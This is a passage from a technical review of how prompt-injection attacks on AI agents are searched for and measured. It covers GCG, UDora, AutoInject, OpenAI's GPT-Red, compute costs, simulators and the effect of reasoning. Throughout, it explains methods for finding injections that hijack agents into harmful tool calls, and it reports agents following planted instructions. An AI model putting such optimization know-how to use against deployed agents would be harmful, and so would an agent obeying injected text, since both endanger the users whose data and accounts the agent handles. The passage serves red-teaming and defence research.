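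A search that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates also tends to keep the luckiest. If 100 injections each succeed exactly 5% of the time and each is tested six times, about 26 will show at least one success, and about three will show two or more. The top scorer will usually have two successes in six runs, a measured rate of 33%, although it is no better than the rest.

Suppose that 95 of the 100 injections succeed 5% of the time and the other five succeed 20% of the time. After six runs each, about five injections will have two or more successes, and about three of those will be weaker ones that did well by chance. Testing these five another 100 times each, and counting only the new runs, would usually show which are better. This takes about 1,100 runs, compared with 43,500 for testing all 100 injections 435 times. But the first round is so short that it usually eliminates three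 of the five better injections.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) point out in *The Great Pretender* that jailbreak methods usually accept a prompt after a single response that the judge labels harmful. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, the share of attacks that passed ten further checks rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Much of the inconsistency in those further checks came from the judge and disappeared when they set its temperature to zero. A fixed check of the environment, as in AgentDojo, also removes the judge's randomness but leaves the agent's.

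Requiring ten successes in a row would be too strict for rare harms, since an injection that works half the time would pass only one in 1,024 such tests on average. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) instead proposes running each attack several times and using its success rate to measure its quality. This also ranks unreliable attacks, but choosing the attack with the highest measured rate favours lucky ones unless the tester remeasures that attack on new runs.

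Hofer and colleagues ran each optimization four times from different random starting points and tested each resulting injection six times. Six runs are too few to judge an individual injection, but the headline figures are averages over 80 pairs of user and injection tasks, with 24 runs per pair, and not results for the best injection only. To test whether injections tuned on the small model Qwen3-4B also work on other models, they chose task pairs with injections that had already succeeded on Qwen3-4B. In this selected set, single-task GCG had a success rate of 61.3% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 23.0% overall, and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. If the 61.3% comes from the same runs that they used for the selection, lucky runs on Qwen3-4B explain some of the drop between models.

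### Random and gradient-guided proposals

Hofer and colleagues also tested how much GCG's gradients help by comparing it with a version that proposed token replacements at random but was otherwise the same, including how it chose among them. On the Slack and office tasks with Qwen3-4B, random proposals succeeded in about 33% of runs and gradient-guided ones in about 25%. Over repeated attempts, they breached about 67% and 50% of task pairs, respectively.

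Each setting had 20 task pairs, so the second difference amounts to about seven pairs. That is weak evidence that random proposals are better, but it does suggest that gradients didn't give GCG a large advantage here. Hofer and colleagues suggest that success varies too irregularly with the text for local gradient information to help much.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of delay. The target was a fixed opening sentence, so no sampled action or tool reply came between the injection and the quantity GCG optimized, and the program could differentiate that quantity directly. Something other than delay must therefore have limited the gradient's usefulness. One reason may be that the gradient describes the effect of tiny adjustments, while GCG has to swap whole tokens. Neither version used an accurate gradient of the final harm, so the experiment also doesn't show whether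 one would have helped.

Geisler and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern for jailbreaks. With Llama 3 8B, random proposals did worse than gradient-guided ones. But random proposals selected by the paper's response-based objective did much better than ordinary GCG, which uses the fixed opening for both proposing and selecting. The choice of objective mattered more than using gradients to propose changes. If this result carries over to delayed injections, which nobody has shown, the compute needed for a good selection score is a bigger concern than the lack of a gradient.

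### Success over repeated attempts

An attack that usually fails can still succeed if the attacker gets enough tries. Against GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues' two versions of TAP had nearly the same success rate per run, 4.5% for single-task attacks and 4.7% for universal ones, but over repeated attempts the universal attacks breached 30% of task pairs, while the single-task attacks breached about 14%.

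If each of the 24 runs on a pair had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the universal attacks would have breached more than two thirds of the pairs. Fewer were breached, so the successes must have been concentrated in some pairs. Dividing the overall rate by the share of pairs breached gives an average success rate on the breached pairs of about 16% for universal attacks and 32% for single-task attacks. Single-task tuning produced attacks that worked on fewer tasks but succeeded more reliably on those tasks.

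The US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar concentration. It tried attacks for five injection tasks 25 times each against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, the rate over 25 attempts would have been practically 100%, so in some cases nearly every attempt must have failed.

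The average success rate per run is not enough to predict the result of many attempts. If all cases have a 5% success rate, 24 independent attempts will breach about 71% of them. If a tenth of cases have a 50% rate and the rest have zero, the average is still 5%, but no number of attempts will breach more than 10% of cases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for variation between cases by giving each its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. The method fits the distribution to a few attempts per case and uses it to predict the success rate over many attempts.

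Comparing a success rate over many tries with a rate from a single try is unfair. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and GCG 31%. The first method was counted as successful on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while GCG got one response. With 392 tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent Llama 2 7B harmful requests with no jailbreak, sampling 50 responses per request at a high temperature. The model gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that an earlier study had measured for its best jailbreak, though with a different judge. A new search method should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

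In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) treat this as a question of how to divide a fixed amount of computation between improving a prompt and sampling more responses to it. One optimization step took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as sampling one response, depending on the method. Shifting some computation to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same total, or reached the same success rate with up to 100 times less computation. Later prompts were consistently better than the first one in each search only for GCG and, to a lesser extent, one other method. Some of the other methods' apparent progress came from having more tries.

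Beyer and colleagues worked with chatbots of at most 8 billion parameters, where each retry generates one more short answer. Retrying with an agent requires another run with all its tool calls, so repetition loses some of its efficiency advantage. A tester can still reset the mailbox and try again, but an outside attacker usually has to send another email and wait for the user's agent to read it.

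## The cost of simulating long runs

The cost of a search for an injection is the number of candidates N, times the number of runs per candidate K, times the cost of one run c:

$$C = N \times K \times c$$

Rare harms raise K, because a tester needs many runs to tell two low success rates apart. A long gap between exposure and harm raises c, because a longer run needs more model calls and each call processes a longer prompt.

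### How cost grows with the number of steps

The whole context goes back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, step t processes 1,000 × t tokens, and a run of T steps processes

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. That is 15,000 tokens for 5 steps and 1.275 million for 50, so ten times as many steps take 85 times as much processing.

Prefix caching removes most of this work. The server keeps its intermediate results for the part of the prompt it has already processed and computes only the new part. In the 50-step run, it computes 50,000 tokens and rereads 1.225 million from the cache. Providers still charge for the reread tokens, typically about a tenth of the normal input price according to *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026). At that rate, excluding the text the model generates, the 50-step run costs as much as 172,500 uncached tokens and the 5-step run as much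 as 6,000. The longer run therefore still costs about 29 times as much, although it has only ten times as many steps.

Kumar applied this kind of calculation to 600 published runs of coding agents, whose median length was between 60 and 134 steps depending on the model and the surrounding software. With near-ideal caching, 98.6% of input tokens would come from the cache, and a cost estimate that ignored caching would be about seven times too high. The number of steps explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the average size of a tool's reply explained 4%. Part of that is true by definition, since every extra step adds a charge, but it suggests that a tester who wants cheaper runs should look for ways to skip steps before trying to shorten tool replies.

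Real caches often do worse than this. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports hit rates that vary widely between applications, up to 99%. Long runs also create large caches, and *DualPath* (2026) describes how these outgrow a server's memory and have to be stored on slower disks. A search with hundreds of simultaneous long runs would add to that problem.

Caching also helps less across candidates than within a run. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains that reuse ends at the first token that differs, because each stored result depends on all the tokens before it. Two runs with different injections can therefore share only the work up to the injection. The tester has to run every step after exposure separately for each candidate, and when the harm comes late, those are most of the steps.

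### Fixed targets and full runs

GCG doesn't need to run the agent because it scores candidates against a fixed sentence. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, one search scored about 205,000 candidates in roughly 1.5 hours on a single Nvidia H200 processor, or about 26 milliseconds per candidate.

If each candidate instead needed a full one-minute run, the same search, with 256 candidates at each of 800 steps, would take 142 days in sequence. Running each step's candidates in parallel would cut the wait to about 13 hours, but it would use the same amount of computation, and each candidate would still get only one yes-or-no result.

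The published times for searches on AgentDojo look closer together than this:

| Search | What it scores | Time per search | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task | Probability of a fixed sentence | 1.5 hours | Hofer and colleagues |
| GCG, universal | The same, over 18 task pairs | 21.9 hours | Hofer and colleagues |
| TAP, one task | Judge's rating of the first response | 0.6 hours | Hofer and colleagues |
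| TAP, universal | The same, over 18 task pairs | 2.4 hours | Hofer and colleagues |
| AutoInject, one task | Up to 260 runs of the agent | About 1.5 hours | Chen and colleagues |

The hours are a poor measure of computation. TAP is quick partly because it can try only about 120 candidates, with at most eight branches, three variants of each and five rounds. Its attacker model, GPT-5, ran on OpenAI's servers, so the 0.6 hours include time spent waiting for GPT-5 but are little indication of how much computing it did.

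AutoInject is the only method in the table that learns from the final check of the environment. It completed 260 runs, at roughly 21 seconds each, in the time GCG took to score about 205,000 candidates. It spent most of that time waiting for the target model's provider to respond. The two searches used different hardware and attacked different models, so the ratio gives only a rough idea of how much longer a full run takes than scoring a candidate. AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly short. If a longer attack made each run ten times slower, 260 runs would take 15 hours for a single pair of user task and injection task.

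Price and computation already limit what researchers measure. AutoInject would take nearly 247,000 runs to use its whole budget on all 949 AgentDojo cases, although it stops early on a case once a suffix achieves the attacker's goal and the agent also completes the user's task. Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only the 144 banking cases because of the price of access, and Hofer and colleagues restricted their study to 80 task pairs to keep the computation feasible.

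Training a single attacker model on many tasks can reduce the number of runs needed per task. RL-Hammer, a reinforcement learning method that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, had a budget of 3,900 runs for 114 banking tasks, or about 34 per task. The saving depends on how well what the model learns transfers to other tasks. When Chen and colleagues tested RL-Hammer's attacks on tasks from all four AgentDojo settings, the only successes against GPT-5 nano were on the two banking tasks.

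A tester can also shortlist injections using a quick score and do full runs only on those. Fifty one-minute runs for each of 100 shortlisted injections would take about three and a half days if done one after another. But an effective injection that scores too low for the shortlist never gets a full run.

### Starting at the point of exposure

Everything before exposure is the same for every candidate, so a tester can run that part once, save the state and start each trial from there. The savings depend on when exposure happens. In the 50-step example without caching, skipping the first 10 steps saves only 4% of the processing, because the early prompts are short. Skipping the first 40 saves 64%. The method is therefore most useful when the agent reads the injection late and acts on it soon after. It helps least with long delays between exposure and harm, which are the reason runs need so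 much processing.

Saving the state also makes the cache more useful. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) compared independent runs with runs branched from a saved point, using simulated airline and retail customers and no attacker. The identical opening shared by independent runs covered only about 0.5% of their tokens, because random differences appeared almost at once. In branched runs, it covered 35% to 43%. On the airline tasks, branching cut the agent's token use by about 20%, before counting the method's own overhead.

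Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, started agents at the point of exposure for a different reason. They were testing computer-use agents, which operate a desktop and browser through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the injection, and a failure of that kind shows nothing about whether the agent would have resisted. Their "decoupled" setting uses prepared actions to bring the agent to the right page. They then ran 50 of the tasks from the beginning as well:

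| Agent | Success from exposure | Success from the start | Runs from the start that never reached the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% | 4 of 50 |
| Operator, without safety checks | 94% | 42% | 11 of 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% | 15 of 50 |

All the success rates count completed harm. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop largely to limits on the agents' abilities, such as getting lost. This explanation fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed to reach the injection in 15 runs and tried but failed to complete the attack in 7 more. It fits Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, less well. With its safety checks off, Operator had 26 fewer successes, and getting lost can explain at most 11 of those. It ignored the injection in 16 runs. When the safety checks were on, they stopped 30 of the 50 runs.

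Some of the drop is probably due to how the team chose the tasks. They picked the 50 tasks on which attacks had succeeded most often from the point of exposure, and in that setting they normally counted a task as breached if any of three runs succeeded, so lower rates on a fresh test would not be surprising. The drop may also occur because an agent that reaches the page by itself has its earlier reasoning and actions in its context, which may keep it on the user's task. A tester can partly correct for this by saving the state from several natural runs and starting some trials from each.

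What starting at exposure leaves out can be written as a product. If the agent can encounter the injection only once, then

$$J(x) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{exposure})$$

and the shortcut measures only the second factor. For ranking injections this does no harm as long as their wording doesn't affect whether the agent reads them. For estimating how often an attack would succeed in practice, it leaves out half the calculation. The missing factor is also changing as agents improve. In the same 50 tasks, two later agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, never failed to reach the injection.

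### Simulated environments

A language model can also make testing easier by simulating the environment. When the agent requests a file search, for example, the simulator writes a plausible list of files. This can save a lot of engineering. *EnvSimBench* (2026) reports that a small specialized simulator cut the cost of generating test environments by over 90%. But each run may not be cheaper. AgentDojo's mailbox is ordinary software that costs almost nothing to run, and replacing it with a model would add a model call to every step. Simulation makes more sense where the real system is slow, unavailable or too risky to attack.

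Simulating a run reduces fidelity, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as whether an environment works in a way that resembles the real one. An environment can run without errors and still lack fidelity. Long runs make fidelity harder to maintain because later replies have to agree with earlier ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tests simulators for this consistency, for instance by checking whether a file the agent wrote earlier has the right contents when the agent reads it again.

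Small error rates add up over a long run. If a simulator gets each reply wrong with an independent probability of 2%, about 90% of 5-step runs will be free of errors, but only 36% of 50-step runs. Many errors will be harmless, but one wrong reply can invalidate everything after it. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a case from ALFWorld, a text-based household game. An agent tried to put down an object using a command that the game doesn't support. The simulator treated the command as successful and continued from a situation that could never have occurred. The run was consistent and appeared to succeed, but the same actions failed in the real game.

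Errors like this are especially damaging when the harm is rare. If an injection succeeds in 1% of runs and the simulator makes 2% of the failures look like successes, about two thirds of the apparent successes will be false. In the running example, a real file search might return nothing useful at step 3, while a simulator biased toward helpful results might invent the file the attacker wants. A search for injections that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will tend to collect ones whose scores these errors inflate.

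A simulator that reads the conversation to write the next reply may also react to the injection, which an ordinary file search doesn't do. The tester can expose both kinds of error by replaying only the few best candidates in the real environment or a faithful copy of it.

### OpenAI's automated attackers

The best-known attempt to search over long runs is the automated attacker OpenAI described in December 2025, built to test the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. It is a language model trained end to end by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether its attacks work. OpenAI chose this method because the harmful tasks take many steps and the success signal is sparse and delayed.

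While reasoning about an attack, OpenAI's attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which works out how the browser agent would respond to the text and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before committing to a final version. Each final attack therefore requires several simulated runs, but the traces provide much more information than a single pass or fail. A trace might show, for example, that the agent opened the right file and then stopped to ask the user for confirmation.

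OpenAI reports long attacks, some running to hundreds of steps, which are good evidence that a well-resourced search can find delayed harms. But the company didn't publish success rates, the amount of computing used or any measure of the simulator's accuracy. It also didn't say whether the simulator runs the real agent in a copy of the browser or has a model imitate parts of the process, or exactly what counted as success during training. Readers therefore can't tell from the announcement how much computing it takes to find one long attack, or how much the traces helped.

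OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attacker model that trains against a varied group of defending models while those models train to resist it. Wallace and colleagues report that this used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and they call it the largest published training run of its kind for safety. They give only this comparison, so the number of operations and the cost in money remain unknown.

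GPT-Red's training shortens simulations by starting them where the defender is exposed to the injection. It picks a place in a defender's run, usually a tool's reply, lets the attacker edit it, and resumes the run from there. The attacker can use a limited number of queries to test drafts first. It often sees the probabilities of the defender's tokens, and sometimes the rest of the run. Only the final attack earns a reward, so an attacker that tests ten drafts uses eleven partial runs for each reward.

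Using runs to revise an attack seems to work better than using them for independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. In these tasks the attacker writes a message to make a model break an earlier instruction, so the comparison doesn't show how much revision helps when the harm comes many tool calls later. In a separate test on stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red kept finding attacks on hard tasks after an untrained GPT-5.5 had stalled. That test counted only the attacker's tokens, not the compute needed to run the target.

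OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that GPT-Red developed attacks on a simulated version of an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, then used them on the real one. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The result is encouraging because it shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a real system. It doesn't show how often they do, since the test covered only one system and the simulation closely mirrored it.

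### Developers and outsiders

Much of this depends on access only a developer has. OpenAI can save a run at the point where the agent encounters the injection, resume it with a thousand different injections, and read the agent's private reasoning each time. GPT-Red usually had the user's latest message and the text it was about to replace, whereas an attacker emailing a stranger has to guess the user's request.

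An outsider can still build a substitute by paying for access to a commercial model and connecting it to an invented mailbox. They can then run a search like AutoInject's, which needs 260 runs and a modest graphics card. The substitute may lack the real product's filters and confirmation requests, and the outsider has to guess the product's instructions and tools. If those guesses are wrong, the search may settle on injections that work only on the substitute, just as it might with an inaccurate simulator.

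Searching on a small open model would be cheaper still, but injections found that way often fail on other models. When Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fewer than 2% of runs succeeded. An outsider who wants to attack one of those models will usually have to pay for runs on the model itself or a closely related one. Testing on the live product can also reveal the attack through failed attempts. OpenAI says it can use techniques it observes in real attacks in its own testing and to improve its defences.

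## Reasoning between the injected text and the action

GCG needs little compute because it optimizes for a fixed opening sentence. This target suits a chatbot because the opening and the harm belong to the same answer, and a chatbot that has started to comply will often keep writing. An agent usually reasons before it acts. In the running example, after opening the messages, the agent might write several paragraphs about what the user wants and how to organize the summary before it chooses a tool. Its first words affect that choice only through the text it writes in between.

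### The moving-target problem

Write z for the agent's reasoning and a for the action that follows it. With h for the rest of the context and x for the injection, the probability of the action is

$$P(a \mid h, x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, x)\; P(a \mid z, h, x)$$

The injection appears in both factors because it affects both what reasoning the agent is likely to write and what the agent does after a given piece of reasoning. A fixed opening replaces this whole sum with one short text that the tester made up. *UDora* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025) gives two reasons why this works badly for agents. Agents rarely begin by announcing an action, because their training or prompt makes them reason first. The style of the reasoning also varies with the model, the system prompt and the task, so no single opening fits them all. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) similarly reports that the best style for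 injected text depends on the model.

The tester can edit the agent's own reasoning so that it leads to the attacker's action and use the result as the target, but this target fits only the version of the injection that the agent was responding to. When the search changes the injection, the agent's reasoning changes too and no longer matches the target. The right target therefore depends on the text that the tester is optimizing, which is known as the moving-target problem.

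Suppose the target has the agent remark that one message looks urgent and then search the files. The attacker's search finds a wording that makes the file search 90% likely after that remark, but with that wording the agent makes the remark in only 2% of runs. The injection scores very well but succeeds by this route in only 1.8% of runs. The same kind of mismatch occurs when a live agent departs from a recorded trajectory, but here it arises within a single step, before any tool has run, so it can affect even an attack that does its harm in the first action after exposure.

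Targeting the tool call directly doesn't seem to help. On a reduced set of tasks, Hofer and colleagues found that targeting an affirmative sentence worked better than targeting the exact call, which is long and fails if any part of its format is wrong.

One of Zhang, Yang and Li's results fits their explanation. On AgentHarm, a jailbreak benchmark in which the user asks an agent to do something harmful, GCG with a fixed opening succeeded 99.4% of the time with Ministral 8B and 60.8% with Llama 3.1 8B. Ministral often called the tool immediately, despite instructions to reason first. But it was also an easier target, since it complied with 81.8% of the requests without any attack, compared with 39.8% for Llama.

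### UDora

UDora, the attack method that Zhang, Yang and Li developed, deals with the moving target by updating it. In each round, the software runs the agent with the current injection and records its response, along with the probabilities of the tokens. It finds places in the response where the name of the attacker's chosen tool would fit best according to those probabilities, and writes the name there. The altered response becomes the target. The software then adjusts the injection to increase

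$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{q} P(w \mid h, x, \tilde{z}_{<j_i})$$

where w is the tool's name, $\tilde{z}$ is the altered response and $j_1, \dots, j_q$ are the places where the name now appears. As in GCG, gradients suggest token replacements, and a score related to U selects among them. The agent then responds to the new injection, and the process repeats until it calls the tool.

Each target is mostly the agent's own recent writing, so it stays close to what the agent would currently say. The extra computation is modest because the 128 candidates in a round share one target and the agent writes only one new response per round.

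Inserting the name in several places at once creates a small credit assignment problem. A model is more likely to write a name that already appears in its text, so a later place may score well only because the software inserted the name earlier. UDora therefore counts a later place only if the candidate injection would make the agent write the name at every earlier place. In its other mode, UDora adds places one at a time.

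Zhang, Yang and Li tested UDora on two benchmarks with planted text. In InjecAgent, a tool's reply contains an instruction from the attacker, and they used 100 cases in which the plain instruction had failed. WebShop simulates an online shop, and the attacker wants the agent to choose a product that doesn't match the user's request. They used 60 such cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates were:

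| Method | InjecAgent | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with a fixed opening | 77% | 15% |
| UDora, places added one at a time | 93% | 56.75% |
| UDora, all places at once | 81% | 33.25% |
| UDora, success in any setting | 99% | 61.75% |

The headline figures of 99% and 61.75% are in the last row, which counts a case as a success if any combination of mode and number of places worked, whereas GCG had only one setting. The middle rows also use the best results across different numbers of places. With that number fixed, UDora scored between 88% and 92% on InjecAgent when adding places one at a time, and between 75% and 81% when using them all at once. This fairer comparison shows a gain over GCG of 11 to 15 percentage points for the first mode and almost none for the second. The WebShop gap is much larger, and choosing the best of a few settings is unlikely to explain it.

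Neither benchmark measured final harm here. On InjecAgent, an attack counted as successful if the agent chose the attacker's first tool, although the data-stealing attacks also require a second step to send the data out. On WebShop, an attack counted as successful if the agent clicked on the product. This is a common way to score injections, and in the running example it would be like ending the evaluation at the file search.

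Both models date from 2024, have about 8 billion parameters and reasoned because they were prompted to. The software also recorded the agent's response with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so each injection had to work with only one piece of reasoning. A live agent that samples its text may reason in many ways about the same email. UDora also needs token probabilities, while several commercial models don't even show their reasoning. Zhang, Yang and Li were able to use it to make an email agent built on GPT-4o disclose recent mail because that model returned probabilities, but they presented this as a case study without a success rate.

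### When the agent decides

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much of an attack's outcome depends on the reasoning. They saved AgentDojo runs at the point of exposure and resumed each one several times. If some saved situations always lead the agent to comply and the others never do, reading the injection settles the outcome. If every situation leads to compliance half the time, everything depends on what the agent writes afterwards. They calculate the share of the variation that is already fixed at exposure as

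$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

where p(s) is the chance of compliance from situation s and $\bar{p}$ is the average chance. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model with an optional reasoning mode, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. These figures count any harmful call containing the attacker's details as compliance, including incomplete attacks. With AgentDojo's own check, which requires the full goal, V fell from 0.89 to 0.57.

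To see when the rest of the outcome was settled, they cut the reasoning short at several points and had the agent continue four times from each. On the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of the variation in outcome that remained when the agent read the injected text, and the first 70% settled 62%. The decision formed gradually, which counts against any method that targets the opening words of the reasoning.

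This kind of resampling could also give a tester the missing estimates of an attack's progress at intermediate points. But each estimate requires four continuations. On the banking tasks, Jia and colleagues followed the continuations for only one more turn, so they provide little evidence about harm many steps later.

Two of their observations also show why a tool's name in the reasoning is an imperfect target. In banking situations that could go either way, the agent discussed the injection early in most of the runs where it complied, but also in nearly half of those where it resisted. In another run, the agent did not mention the injected text or the password it was asked to change in the first half of its reasoning, yet it changed the password in that run and in all four continuations from the halfway point. UDora stops only when the agent calls the tool, so a misleading mention would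 waste search effort but not produce a false success.

Reasoning also makes each test noisier. Two runs of the same model from the same saved point usually agreed in 90% to 99% of cases without reasoning, but in only 65% to 94% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already inconsistent without reasoning. Switching reasoning off to save money is risky because it changes which attacks work. Across situations, Qwen3-8B's chance of complying when it reasoned had a correlation of 0.61 with its chance when it didn't, compared with 0.98 when only the sampling settings changed.

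### Whether longer reasoning protects

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that many kinds of attack succeeded less often, in some cases almost never, when OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer, though there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports a similar benefit against prompt injection for smaller open models, but finds that longer reasoning made models less robust if attackers could see the reasoning. In jailbreak tests reported in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), by contrast, the model s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when its reasoning was minimal and 80% when the prompt encouraged very long reasoning.

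The most useful comparisons test the same model with reasoning on and off. Jia and colleagues made such comparisons, as did *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) and Anthropic's 2026 system cards (the safety reports for its models) for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Comparing models from different developers is less informative about reasoning, because *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* found that robustness depended more on model family and training than on raw capability.

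| Model and test | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AgentDojo | 42% | 32% | Jia and colleagues |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, AgentDojo banking | 6% | 51% | Jia and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo banking and Slack | 62% | 80% | Jia and colleagues |
| Qwen-Flash, banking | 33% | 66% | *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* |
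| Claude Sonnet 4.5, coding | 31.6% | 18.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, computer use | 19.0% | 41.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 40.3% | 19.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 84.9% | 90.9% | Anthropic |

The rows use different attacks, so only the two rates within a row are comparable. The effect of reasoning differs between models and, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, between tasks. It can also change with the attacker. The Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 figures come from a strong automated attacker. Against a weaker version of it, both effects reversed. Reasoning raised the attack success rate from 0.15% to 0.3% for Sonnet 5 and lowered it from 3.6% to 2.7% for Opus 5. The Opus 5 figures are harder to interpret because a safety classifier sent many requests meant for Opus 5 to an older model.

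Some earlier comparisons are unreliable. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan, which ran the coding tests, had labelled runs of Claude 5 models in previous system cards as "without thinking" when those runs had used reasoning.

Reasoning plausibly has two opposing effects, which would explain the mixed results. It gives the agent a chance to notice that the user never asked for an action, but it also makes the agent better at carrying out a complicated attack. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* suggests that reasoning makes Qwen-Flash better at carrying out attacks but no better at detecting them. If reasoning had both effects in another model, it might cut the share of runs with a first deviating action from 40% to 30% but raise the share of those runs that completed the attack from 50% to 80%. The final harm would then rise from 20% to 24% of all runs. A tester who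 counted only deviations would conclude that reasoning had helped.

The amount of reasoning is also a poor guide to how much protection it gives. Jia and colleagues tried three attack wordings on the banking tasks, and Qwen3-8B reasoned for about 1,100 to 1,200 tokens for each. Reasoning lowered the attack success rate by 22 percentage points for the wording written as if it came from the user and by 7 points for each of the other two. The researchers suspect the agent deliberates more usefully when both requests appear to come from the user, but they haven't tested this.

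Hofer and colleagues found that injections tuned on Qwen3-4B succeeded slightly less often on the reasoning variant of Qwen3-235B than on Qwen3-235B itself. The success rate was 21.7% compared with 24.4% for single-task injections, and 22.3% compared with 29.6% for universal ones. This is weak evidence because the test used only 20 task pairs. It also doesn't show how well either model would withstand a search for injections that work against it.

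### Clarifying questions

The agent's reasoning can also lead it to ask the user a question. GPT-5 often responded to Hofer and colleagues' injections by asking for more details, even when the injection told it not to, and this was a common reason the attacks failed. In AgentDojo nobody answers, so the run ends without harm. A real user would see a question about something they never requested and might realize something was wrong.

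The protection is weaker when the attack resembles the user's task. In one case, GPT-5 was handling a bill with planted payment details. It flagged the account number as unusual and requested confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan. A user who expected to pay a bill might confirm, so a run that the benchmark records as a failed attack could still end in harm.

GPT-5 sometimes follows planted instructions without stopping to ask. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer command-line tasks, and attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 26.3% of runs according to a judge and 25.8% according to fixed checks. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a necessary part of the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of attacked runs. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, the injections that worked on GPT-5 also fitted into the user's task, while orders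 to abandon the task mostly failed. Careful reasoning about how to finish a task offers little protection against an instruction that looks like part of it.

### Plans and paraphrases

An agent often acts on an injection only after doing something else. When Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning, it followed the injection in its first action after exposure in only 29% of the banking runs where it complied. By the time an agent acts, its context may contain a plan or summary it wrote, and CausalArmor's tests suggested that the attack can persist through that text.

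An injection that works through its meaning can survive paraphrase, but GCG's strings can depend on exact tokens. Hofer and colleagues had to reject candidates that would split into different tokens when the model read them back as text. An agent's summary is unlikely to reproduce such strings exactly, so an injection that depends on exact tokens has to take effect before the summary replaces it.

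Nguyen and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. It lowered the average attack success rate by 16.3 percentage points from a baseline of 58.2%, but raised it slightly for GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B. Explicit warnings about injections lowered the average by 43.9 points. An agent's own summary may remove more than a general paraphrase, because the agent writes it to serve the user's task and may leave out the planted request.

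Summaries also change the gradient of the final harm. Suppose the agent writes a summary at step m, and from then on the summary replaces the injected text in its context. Later steps no longer depend directly on x, so their terms drop out of the formula:

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ H(\tau) \sum_{t=e+1}^{m} \nabla_x \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, x) \right]$$

The later steps still determine whether H is 0 or 1, but the injection can influence them only through what the agent has written or done by step m. If the agent in the running example summarizes its progress after searching the files, the injection has to shape that summary so that the agent later reads the right file and sends it to the right address. The attack fails if the summary keeps the request but omits the address. If each of three successive summaries keeps the exact address 80% of the time, the address survives all three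 in only about half of runs. The same applies to notes that an agent saves for later sessions.

The moving-target problem is worse for delayed harms. UDora can update its target by resampling one response while the injected text is still in the context. Once a summary has replaced that text, the tester would need to know which summaries lead to harm, and each new injection changes both the summary and all the reasoning that follows.

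## Optimizing for the first deviating action

Most searches for injections optimize for signs that the agent is turning from the user's task to the attacker's, rather than for the final harm. In the running example, the agent turns at step 3 with the file search, its first deviating action. The deviation rate d(x) is the share of runs with injection x that contain such an action. The surrogate objective is to maximize d(x), in the hope that the rate of final harm, J(x), rises with it.

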